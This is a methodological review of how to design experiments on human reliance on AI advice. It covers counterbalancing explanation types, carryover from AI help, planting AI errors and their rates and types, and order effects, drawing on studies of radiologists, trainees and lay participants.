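Each participant judges every X-ray once, and across the four groups every X-ray appears with every explanation. Each set should contain the same number of wrong AI answers, so that nobody sees most of the errors under one explanation. Combining the four rotations with the four Williams orders makes 16 versions of the experiment. A simpler alternative keeps Set 1 in the first block, Set 2 in the second and so on, and uses only the four Williams orders. Each explanation is still paired with each set equally often, but the experimenter can no longer tell whether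 higher scores in the last block come from practice or from easier X-rays.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, rotated individual questions instead of sets. They had three language models answer exam or trivia questions. Participants read what the model had written and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers prompted the models to write in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). In each of three experiments, about 60 people judged answers to 40 questions each, from a pool of about 350. Nobody saw a question twice, and across participants each question appeared about equally often in each style.

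Sixty people each judged 40 questions, making 2,400 judgements, but 350 questions in nine styles make 3,150 pairings, so many pairings were never judged. Rotating the styles made them comparable on average, because each was attached to a similar mix of easy and hard questions, but the rotation could not be used to measure how style affected any particular question.

The wording strongly affected participants' ratings. They gave the lowest probabilities when the model wrote that it was not sure, higher ones when it was somewhat sure, and the highest when it was sure. Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour a difference over no difference, were above 100 for both steps in all three experiments (anything above 10 counts as strong). Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one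 wrong answer, the chance that a participant rated the right one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence (guessing would give 50%). The data moderately favoured no difference between the two.

Separate groups totalling 122 people had seen the models' ordinary explanations, written without any instruction about confidence. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 59–60% of the time, whereas the models' internal probabilities did so 75–78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements in the rotated data where the assigned wording happened to match. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings of people who had seen ordinary explanations.

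Rotation has the advantage of letting researchers test a policy that nobody ran. But participants in these experiments saw "I am sure" attached to both good and bad answers, and people who use a model whose wording is reliable might learn to pay more attention to that wording. Participants also saw all three wordings and could compare them. Someone who only reads "I am somewhat sure" might react to it differently. As Data Colada notes, moving from a between-subjects to a within-subjects design can make the effect itself larger or smaller.

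Better ratings also did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, where participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, they agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change this. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They may have recognised doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

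### Evidence that help from AI carries over

Carryover matters because AI help can affect how people perform after it ends. The help made people perform worse afterwards in some recent experiments and better in others.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group could use a GPT-5 chatbot on the first 12. The chatbot had been given the solutions, so participants could get the right answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped more (20% against 11%).

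Part of this gap may come from the exclusion rule. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group that could copy the AI's answers. After all exclusions, including those for inattention, the group without AI had lost 26% of its members and the AI group 3%. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by starting with a short unaided test. They also gave the control group a side panel that later disappeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%, p = .019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%).

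The second of the two fractions experiments is more convincing, and it suggests a modest effect. Most of the decline was among people who reported using the AI to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. The participants were medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were learning to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. In the second study, one group diagnosed 15 cases with an AI and then another 15 alone. The AI outlined the nodule and gave a probability of cancer along with seven measured features, such as volume and location. On the unaided cases, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees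 who had never had the AI. When using the AI, they rejected 76% of its wrong diagnoses but only 14% of its right ones, so they were not simply copying it.

He and colleagues suggest that their trainees learned because the scan stayed in view beside the AI's output and they still had to make the diagnosis themselves. The best performers could also win a prize, whereas pay in the fraction experiments did not depend on accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in the people, task and kind of AI, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Other experiments found little or no carryover. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a decision-making task in which AI help improved performance while it was available but had no detectable effect afterwards.

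Suppose an experimenter compares AI help with no help in both orders, and carryover is the same whichever condition comes next. By the crossover formula, the 6-point loss from the second fraction experiment would make the study overstate the benefit of AI by 3 points, while the 10-point gain among the medical trainees would make it understate the benefit by 5 points. The experimenter cannot correct for carryover in advance without knowing its direction.

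*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of unequal carryover in a fully counterbalanced experiment. Twelve people made tea, sandwiches and a quesadilla and applied a tourniquet. They did each task once without help, once with paper instructions and once with an AI guide in an augmented-reality headset. The researchers used all six possible orders of these conditions. The success rate without help was 20% for people who began without help, 50% for those who had started with paper instructions and 67% for those who had started with the AI.

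Some of this comes from repeating the task. Success with paper instructions was 29% on a first attempt, 60% after starting without help and 75% after starting with the AI. The numbers are small, since 12 people doing four tasks make at most 48 first attempts, split among three conditions. Still, the AI's advantage over no help was 50 percentage points on first attempts (70% against 20%), compared with about 42 if the two orders are averaged as in a simple crossover.

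Most of this evidence compares AI with no AI. A crossover comparing the four explanation types would be biased if some types teach people more than others, and at least one experiment suggests that they may. Trattner cites an exercise-recommendation task in which explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative left people better at deciding on their own than one-sided explanations did. In a crossover, people who saw the contrastive explanations first would have carried that extra skill into the one-sided condition, making the one-sided explanations look more effective than they were.

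### What experimenters can do about it

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) used the simplest remedy, which is to tell participants that each image came from a different model, so that a bad impression of one model would not affect the next judgement. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, looked at butterflies and chest X-rays and decided whether to recommend the model behind each prediction. Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, which varied in whether a score showed them to be faithful, meaning that they reflected how the model really worked, and in whether the highlighted part of the image matched what an expert would look at. People who knew the subject trusted models whose highlights matched their knowledge. People who did not know it tended to go by the score, although not all of those differences were statistically significant.

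The instruction suits this question because the outcome was an opinion about a particular model. It also keeps all the efficiency of a within-subjects design. But Han and colleagues had no group without the instruction, so we can't tell from their results whether it worked. The instruction can stop people from carrying over trust in one system, but even participants who believe it will keep what they have learned about butterflies or about reading highlighted images. It would also defeat the purpose of a study about how people build a mental model of one AI over many cases.

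Researchers can also run all the blocks but base the main comparison on the first one. Participants are randomly assigned their first explanation type and have not yet seen another, so this comparison is free of carryover between types. Trattner makes the same point about single trials. Fresh items prevent people from repeating a remembered answer but not from reusing a strategy, so only the first trial shows the effect of having the tool before other trials influence it. The later blocks can still show how the explanations affect one another.

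Using only the first block makes the comparison less precise. If 50 people go through four explanations, only 12 or 13 start with each. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of a first-block comparison is about 2.8 times that of the full within-subjects comparison. The experimenter also has to decide to use only the first block before seeing the data. Testing for carryover and using only the first block if the test is significant biases the result, because the test and the first-block comparison use the same scores. Scores that are high by chance for one explanation in the first block make carryover look significant and also exaggerate that explanation's advantage.

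A between-subjects design needs more participants but avoids carryover between explanation types. It also resembles ordinary use more closely, because a hospital that buys a system normally gets one kind of explanation, which its staff see every day. People will still learn from case to case, but that learning is part of the effect of the explanation they are using.

A round of unaided cases at the start can recover some of the lost precision. Guo and Deng show that adjusting for an earlier score multiplies the variance by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is here the correlation between the earlier score and the later one. In the four-group example, this reduces the number of people needed from 400 to 300 at ρ = 0.5, and to about 204 at ρ = 0.7. The adjustment should use regression, because subtracting the earlier score helps only if the correlation is above 0.5 and adds noise below that, as Data Colada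 points out.

The choice between a within-subjects design and separate groups depends on how seeing one explanation could affect people's later responses. For quick reactions, such as how confident a sentence sounds, a rotated within-subjects design is efficient and carryover is probably small. For explanations that might teach people the task or change how hard they try, the fraction and cancer experiments are good reasons to use separate groups. A washout period between blocks may reduce tiredness or memory of particular cases, but there is no reason to expect people to lose a skill during a break.

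### Separating present help from lasting change

An employer or a teacher may care more about what people can do after the AI is gone than about the comparison between explanation types, which carryover spoils. Trattner proposes a protocol that measures the two separately, for AI systems that help people judge whether online claims are true.

After an unaided test, the experimenter randomly assigns people to one of four groups. The first sees the AI's verdict before judging each claim. The second sees the evidence and must record a judgement before the verdict appears. The third practises on similar claims without AI, and the fourth spends the same amount of time on an unrelated task. Immediately afterwards, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, and the experimenter randomises whether the AI is available. The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference in accuracy with and without the AI.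 Despite its name, it measures how much the tool helps at that moment, not how much skill people have lost.

A week or two later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference in accuracy on this test between people who practised in different ways. Trattner gives an invented example in which people are right 70% of the time after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice, and the AI adds 20 points while it is available. Practising with AI therefore improves later accuracy by 10 points compared with no practice, but not at all compared with practising alone. A study needs both control groups to measure these differences, which can't be inferred from the 20-point gain.

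The immediate test gives participants more practice, some of it with AI, so it can change the delayed results. Trattner suggests also randomizing who takes it, so that every group includes some people whose delayed scores it has not affected. He also warns that a non-significant difference after two weeks does not prove that two kinds of practice are equally good. To support that claim, the experimenter has to state beforehand what range of differences would be negligible, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it.

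By this standard, neither the fraction experiments nor the cancer study measured lasting change, since both tested people immediately after the AI was removed. Trattner has not yet tested the full protocol, and it would be expensive to run for four explanation types. Each type would need its own practice group, in addition to the two groups without AI, and participants would have to return after a week or more. If 80% returned, the experimenter would have to recruit 25% more people than the final analysis needs.

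## How many model errors to include, and which kinds

Experimenters can observe over-reliance only on items where the AI is wrong, and a good model is rarely wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a participant who judges 40 items will see two wrong answers on average. With only two, that person's over-reliance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Experimenters therefore plant errors, so that the AI in the study is wrong much more often than the AI it represents.

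Planting errors makes over-reliance easier to measure, but the number of errors can determine which of two explanations performs better in the experiment, and it may change how people treat the advice. People may also respond differently to a missed tumour and a false alarm.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The most realistic errors to include are ones the model actually made. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) studied how people judge a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right about 99% of the time, so the study pooled mistakes from several runs and used only near misses, such as a 6 misread as a 0. Each mistake was real, but no single run had produced the whole set.

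Adding real mistakes can also change the mix of cases. For example, including more missed cancers means including more cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, gave radiologists equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard reading found cancer in only 5 of every 1,000 women. Radiologists who notice that half the patients have cancer may read differently, with or without an AI, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set out to study both this effect and the AI's.

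Experimenters can instead write wrong answers for real cases. They can then show the same X-ray to one group with right advice and to another with wrong advice, so that a difference between the groups can't come from the X-ray. But the invented mistakes may be ones that no real system would make. Blatant mistakes will make participants look more vigilant than they are, and unusually plausible ones will make them look more gullible.

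With a fully simulated AI, the experimenters invent every answer, right or wrong, and any accompanying explanation. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) chose this method in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* because they needed exact numbers of several kinds of error, and real models can behave unexpectedly. Simulation gives the most control but cannot show how often a real system makes such errors. It also usually involves misleading participants about the source of the advice.

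The best source of errors therefore depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know how its staff respond to that system's real mistakes. A researcher testing whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions is better off with invented answers, because she can assign them to items at random.

### How the error rate can decide which explanation wins

Let q be the AI's accuracy on the items in the study. On a yes-or-no question, participants end up right if they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, so:

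final accuracy = q × correct adherence + (1 − q) × corrective override

Suppose that people who see explanation A follow 95% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice. People who see explanation B follow 85% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice. Their final accuracy depends on q:

| AI's accuracy (q) | Explanation A | Explanation B | Following all the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
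| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 82.5% | 90% |

An experimenter who makes the AI wrong on half of the items will find that B is 5 points better. A hospital whose AI is right 90% of the time would then choose B and lose 7 points, even though its staff behave exactly as the participants did. The two explanations tie where A's advantage on right advice equals B's advantage on wrong advice:

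0.10 × q = 0.20 × (1 − q), so q = 2/3

The error rate also affects whether people seem to improve on the AI. At q = 50%, both groups do much better than someone who follows all the advice, but at q = 90% neither group does better. People with explanation A outperform the AI only if its accuracy is below about 89%, and people with B only if it is below 80%. A study with many planted errors can therefore make human oversight look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

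Researchers should report correct adherence and corrective override separately, with the number of items behind each. Readers can then put their own system's accuracy into the formula, which they can't do from the final accuracy alone.

### Whether people behave the same at every error rate

This calculation assumes that people would follow the same share of right advice and reject the same share of wrong advice if the AI made fewer mistakes. They may not, because people who have seen many errors may check every answer more carefully.

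The digit experiments varied the error rate directly. In an earlier study by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, participants saw 30 classifications, 6 of them wrong. As an explanation, some also saw three similar images from the network's training data with their labels. The explanations made wrong answers seem more correct but did not increase trust in the network. The researchers suspected that people would not accept a 20% error rate, whatever the explanation.

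Ford and colleagues therefore assigned people to different error rates. In the first experiment, 165 people saw a network that was wrong on 3%, 30% or 60% of items. In the second, 184 people saw one that was wrong on 4%, 12%, 20% or 28%. Participants rated how correct each classification was on a five-point scale and later answered questions about trust.

Trust was highest at the lowest error rates. It fell between 3% and 30% but hardly any further at 60%. The 4% group also rated the network as more correct overall than any other group in its experiment did. Ratings of individual right answers did not change detectably with the error rate in either experiment, but ratings of wrong answers rose slightly, from 1.23 at an error rate of 3% to 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. Explanations again raised the ratings of wrong answers (from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment) without affecting trust.

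Part of the rise could come from the choice of images. The first experiment used 30 items and the second used 25, so the lowest error rates, 3% and 4%, each correspond to a single mistake, which may have been unusually obvious. But in the second experiment, ratings also rose by 0.27 between the groups with error rates of 12% and 20%, who saw about three and five mistakes.

A bigger limitation is that participants only rated the answers. They could read the digits themselves, so they didn't need advice. The experiments show that a system's error rate affects people's attitudes to it, but not that it affects how often they follow or override its advice. Müller and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2003 study by Maltz and Shinar, in which people relied more on visual cues that were usually right, and so made wrong decisions when one was wrong. If this holds for AI advice in general,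 experiments with many planted errors underestimate over-reliance on good systems.

Such a change would not necessarily reverse the ranking of two explanations. At q = 90%, a 10-point fall in corrective override lowers final accuracy by only 1 point, while a 10-point fall in correct adherence lowers it by 9. Explanation B is 7 points behind at that level, so correct adherence would have to rise by about 8 points more among B's users than among A's for B to catch up. Experimenters can check this by running the study at two error rates, such as 10% and 30%, with different participants at each. The lower rate makes the study more expensive, because 60 items then contain only six errors.

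### Radiologists and a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), professionals saw invented advice on real images. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. A purported AI suggested a category for each image. All ten suggestions in a first set of mammograms were right, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. In the next 40, 12 suggestions were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

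| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were far less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They were almost equally accurate when it was right, so a study with an almost perfect AI would have found little difference between them. If the AI is right on 70% of mammograms, as in the set of 40, these rates imply a final accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the gap would shrink from about 10 points to 4.

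Inexperienced radiologists may have followed fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions, because the scale has more than two categories and a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong category. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so part of the drop could come from harder images. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point drop, and the direction of the mistakes also suggests that the AI influenced them. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards it, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

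The experiment gives good evidence that a suggestion can draw a radiologist towards a wrong category. It cannot show how often this would happen with a real product, whose mistakes would be rarer and perhaps easier or harder to recognise. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than demonstrated effects. That seems right for the size of the effect, but a little too cautious about whether the effect exists.

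*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's false alarms involved normal variants of the arteries, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where a vessel begins. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI (19 of 30) and 23% with it (7 of 30). The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With so few readers, this last result is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since very experienced radiologists in the mammography study did much worse with wrong advice.

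### Misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights

A single error rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Müller and colleagues had participants inspect photographs of chocolate moulds, each containing 81 bars, and decide whether one of the bars was faulty. A message first gave a simulated AI's verdict. In one of the two blocks of trials, a red box also marked the bar the AI had supposedly found faulty. All participants completed both blocks, in counterbalanced order.

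The researchers ran two experiments with 30 people each. In the second, all the faults were fractures, the hardest kind to see. Participants made the following percentages of errors:

| What the AI did | Moulds per block | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault but marked another bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |
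| Correctly reported no fault | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Eye tracking helps explain why misplaced boxes did harm. On those moulds, participants looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with the box and 75% without it, and they spent less time searching the other bars when the box was present. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and largely stopped looking. The same habit was harmless after a false alarm because there was no fault to find, and it saved about a second.

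In the mistakes caused by misplaced boxes, participants overruled a correct report of a fault because the AI's explanation pointed to a good bar. The two-by-two table classes these mistakes as under-reliance on the verdict, although participants relied too much on the box. Researchers who score only the verdict would put the AI's accuracy at 80%, but the verdict and the box were both right on only 70% of moulds. They would also miss the main way the explanation did harm.

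Whether the boxes seemed useful depended on the mix of errors. Over all trials, they cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, but when the five situations were weighted equally, the rate was about 23% with or without boxes. Each figure is correct for an AI that produces the corresponding mix, but neither describes a normal chocolate factory, because two-thirds of the moulds in the study were faulty.

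Readers can reweight the table for other systems. On moulds where the AI correctly reports a fault, a correct box prevents about 31 errors per 100 and a misplaced one adds about 25. If people's behaviour stayed the same, boxes would prevent more errors than they added on these moulds unless over 55% of them were misplaced. People would probably stop looking at the boxes long before that, so the real limit is hard to know without testing systems with different shares of misplaced boxes.

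### False positives and false negatives

In medicine, a missed disease usually has different consequences from a false alarm, so people might be more willing to accept one mistake than the other. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using an invented disease and a simulated AI. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always those with one particular mixture of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light.

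Vicente and Matute taught half of their participants that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the other half that mostly light cells did. The AI's mistake on the same sample was therefore a false positive for one half and a false negative for the other. In the first experiment, with 175 students, participants made more mistakes when the AI gave false positives (p = .003). But the AI had erred only on samples with mostly light cells, so the difference could have come from how each set of instructions affected judgments of those samples. In the next two experiments, the AI erred on samples with 60% dark cells instead, so each set of instructions was paired with the opposite type of error. Participants still tended to make more mistakes with false positives, but the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = .269 and p = .060).

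These results do not rule out that the type of error matters to doctors. The participants were not medical experts, the patients were fictional, and neither mistake carried a larger penalty. To test this, an experiment needs a scoring rule that penalizes the two mistakes differently, or participants who already treat them differently.

The same experiments tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance, and the mixed results suggest that a warning may help but shouldn't be depended on. In the first experiment, people made mistakes on 13% of the samples with wrong advice if they had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. The only significant difference was between the first and last of these groups, in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased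 and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning made little difference (32% against 35%), and both groups did far worse than people without AI, who made mistakes on 4% of these samples.

### When errors in one task affect another

Errors can also change how people use correct advice on a different task. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed from sunshine, temperature and wind. For one crop, participants knew that wind mattered most and temperature not at all. For the other, they had to work out the pattern themselves. After studying past results and practising with feedback, they made ten more predictions for each crop and chose each time whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

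Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both an easier and a harder crop. Others had one that was equally good on the easier crop but made large errors on the harder one. People let the AI make 35% of the predictions for the easier crop when it was bad at the harder one, compared with 46% when it was good at both, even though its errors on the harder crop were no reason to reject its predictions for the easier one. In a version where the weather caused rare large surprises instead of constant small ones, the figures were 41% and 52%.

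The reverse comparison gave a less consistent result. When the AI was good at the harder crop but bad at the easier one, people in the version with constant small surprises delegated the harder predictions slightly less often (73% against 78%, not significant). In the version with rare surprises, they delegated them more often (82% against 71%). The AI's errors also differed between the versions. They were occasional and large in the first but constant and moderate in the second, so the difference in results can't be attributed to a single cause.

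Erlei and colleagues also compared rare and constant surprises when the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and found no clear difference in the main analysis. The two crops were very similar tasks, and people might more easily separate an AI's record on X-rays from its record on scheduling. Still, an experimenter who mixes two tasks in one session, or adds easy practice questions with wrong AI answers, should not assume that errors outside the main task leave reliance on it unchanged.

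### Matching right and wrong items for difficulty

Real models tend to fail on difficult cases, and people often do too. Suppose a reader gets 90% of easy X-rays and 60% of difficult ones right, and the AI is right on every easy X-ray and wrong on every difficult one. If the reader never looks at the advice, their answers will still agree with 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. In a one-step study, this reader's over-reliance rate would be 40%, although the AI had no influence on them.

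The most reliable solution is to randomise which items come with wrong advice, so that every X-ray appears with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. This requires the experimenters to invent answers for the AI. Müller and colleagues did something similar with explanations. For each trial with an explanatory box, other participants saw a matching trial without one, with the fault in the same place. In the first experiment, they also spread each type of fault equally across the AI's right and wrong answers. This mattered because participants made errors on 4% of moulds with air bubbles but 45% of moulds with fractures.

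If a study uses the AI's real mistakes, experimenters can first test the items on people without AI, then pair each item the AI got wrong with one it got right that people find equally hard. But an AI's correct answers usually include many easy items, on which people will probably follow correct advice more often. Adherence to correct advice, if measured only on the matched items, will then be too low for the formula. A study can use the matched items to compare responses to right and wrong advice, and the full range of items to estimate final accuracy.

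A group without AI shows how hard the items are in the study itself. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, this group made mistakes on 4% of samples with 60% dark cells but on 13% of samples with 40% dark cells, although the two mixtures mirror each other. The first experiment planted its errors on samples with 40% dark cells and had no group without AI. The 13% mistake rate there among people who knew about the 20% error rate may therefore have had little to do with the AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because the first experiment used students and the third recruited from an online panel.

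### What to tell participants

If participants know that an experimenter invented the advice, they may treat it as a puzzle and look for the trick. Researchers who use invented advice therefore often present it as the output of an AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did in the mammography study. Using a model's real mistakes avoids this deception but can lead to another. If a model is right 99% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on the items the experimenter picks, telling participants it is 99% accurate misleads them about the advice they will see.

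Experimenters can truthfully tell participants that the session contains more errors than normal use would, and give the chance that any one recommendation is wrong. Participants then have some of the information they need to decide rationally. But the first warning experiment suggests that even the wording of an accuracy figure might affect how people use the advice, so every group should get the same wording unless the study is testing the wording. Vicente and Matute rounded the AI's accuracy from 83.3% to 80% to make it easier to understand, which gave participants a slightly wrong prior.

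Planted errors can also teach people something false. After the AI was switched off in the third warning experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples on which it had been wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. People who had read the warning misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from the unwarned group. Vicente and Matute used an invented disease, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody will apply the false lesson to a patient. With real X-rays, the same effect could leave a trainee with a bad diagnostic habit.

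In the debriefing, experimenters should first ask whether participants suspected that the AI was simulated, since suspicion may have changed their answers. They should then tell participants that it was simulated, explain why they planted the errors, go through the items with wrong advice and give the reference answers. If the advice seemed to come from a real product, participants also need to know that its error rate in the study is not evidence about the accuracy of systems they may use at work.

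## When in the session the errors appear

Two people can read the same 20 X-rays with the same five wrong AI answers and still form different opinions of the AI if one sees the errors at the start and the other at the end. Psychologists call this an order effect. It is a primacy effect when people give more weight to what they saw early, and a recency effect when they give more to what they saw last.

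Suppose that a reader estimates the AI's accuracy from four answers, one of which was wrong. The estimate depends on how much weight the reader gives to each answer:

| Weight on answers 1 to 4 | Estimate if the first was wrong | Estimate if the last was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (no order effect) | 75% | 75% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% (primacy) | 60% | 90% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% (recency) | 90% | 60% |

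### What random order balances

The usual precaution is to shuffle the items separately for each participant. Every X-ray is then equally likely to appear in any position, so across many participants the errors come neither early nor late on average. But each participant sees only one sequence. With five wrong answers among 20 items, the chance that the first four answers are all right is:

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 28%

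In the first four items, about 28% of participants see no errors, 47% see one, and 25% see two or more. For that last group, the AI is wrong on at least half of those items.

If an experiment compares two explanations, shuffling favours neither but adds noise. In a group of 25 people, about seven would start with four right answers, but it would not be unusual for one group to have five such people and the other nine. How much this imbalance matters depends on how strongly people respond to early errors.

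### First impressions among experts and novices

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the two most extreme orders by showing one group all the right answers first and the other all the wrong answers first. Participants saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier and a highlighted region to explain it. An entomologist had in fact written the names and drawn the highlights, and 21 of the names were wrong. After every five images, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Of the 111 people whose data were analysed, about half had studied entomology or a related subject at university for at least a year. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little about it.

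The order of right and wrong answers clearly affected the experts' trust but had no detectable effect on the novices'. Experts who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors came, while those who saw the wrong answers first began with low trust and barely raised it. In written comments, 21 of the 28 experts in the first group said their trust had fallen. Only 8 of the 27 in the second group said theirs had risen, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in either order, probably because they could not recognise most of the errors. An early error can give a bad first impression only if people notice it or someone tells them about it.

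Averaged over the eight ratings, trust was higher among experts who saw the right answers first (p < .001), but this is weak evidence of bias because it would also be true of unbiased people. If trust matched the share of right answers so far, the eight ratings would average 80% in that order and 17% in the other, and both groups would finish at 47.5%. The experts' estimates of overall accuracy at the end of the session are better evidence, because they still depended on the order (p < .001) although everyone had by then seen the same images. On a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order across all participants was not quite significant (p = .055). Participants never had to decide whether to use the classifier's answers, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance.

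A later experiment, reported by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, measured how well students performed a task with an AI tool. The tool used a real model to search 30 cooking videos for actions and objects, and the students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or confused. Half of the students started with the rules the model handled well, and half with the rules it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations of the search results. The researchers analysed data from 110 students.

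Students who started with the model's weaknesses judged fewer rules incorrectly than those who started with its strengths, and order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. But their mental model was less accurate, because they underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at. They were also less confident in their estimates. Explanations had no detectable effect on errors. In a forward simulation, where students predicted which video frames the model would match to a search, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, but those who had seen explanations were more confident.

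Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression made students over-rely on the tool. This is plausible, especially since students who saw the tool's strengths first also reported using the explanations more. But the researchers inferred over-reliance from the students' mistakes, not from how often they accepted wrong search results. Students who saw the weaknesses first also did the most difficult checking while they were still fresh, which could have reduced their mistakes even if they formed no lasting impression of the tool.

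### Two larger experiments

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) doubted that these findings would apply to systems that learn from users' corrections. In their task, a fictitious classifier drew a box on a blurred photograph to mark where it had detected a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Misplaced boxes covered either a quarter of the face or none of it.

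In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, half of them easy and half difficult. The classifier was right on 60% of the images in every group, but its accuracy rose, stayed constant or fell between the first 20 images and the last 20:

| Accuracy | Errors in first 20 | Errors in last 20 | Agreement with misplaced boxes on difficult images | Feedback quality | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
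| Rising (40% to 80%) | 12 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| Constant (60%) | 8 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 3.11 |
| Falling (80% to 40%) | 4 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.13 |

Agreement is the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered. Feedback quality is the share of the correct area that the participant's final box covered, averaged over all images. The rating combines answers to four questions about the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness.

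The order had almost no effect on overall feedback quality or on the ratings (p = .909). The clearest effect was on difficult images with misplaced boxes, where people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the classifier less than the constant group did (p = .027) and less than the falling group did (p < .001). Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect that participants were not aware of.

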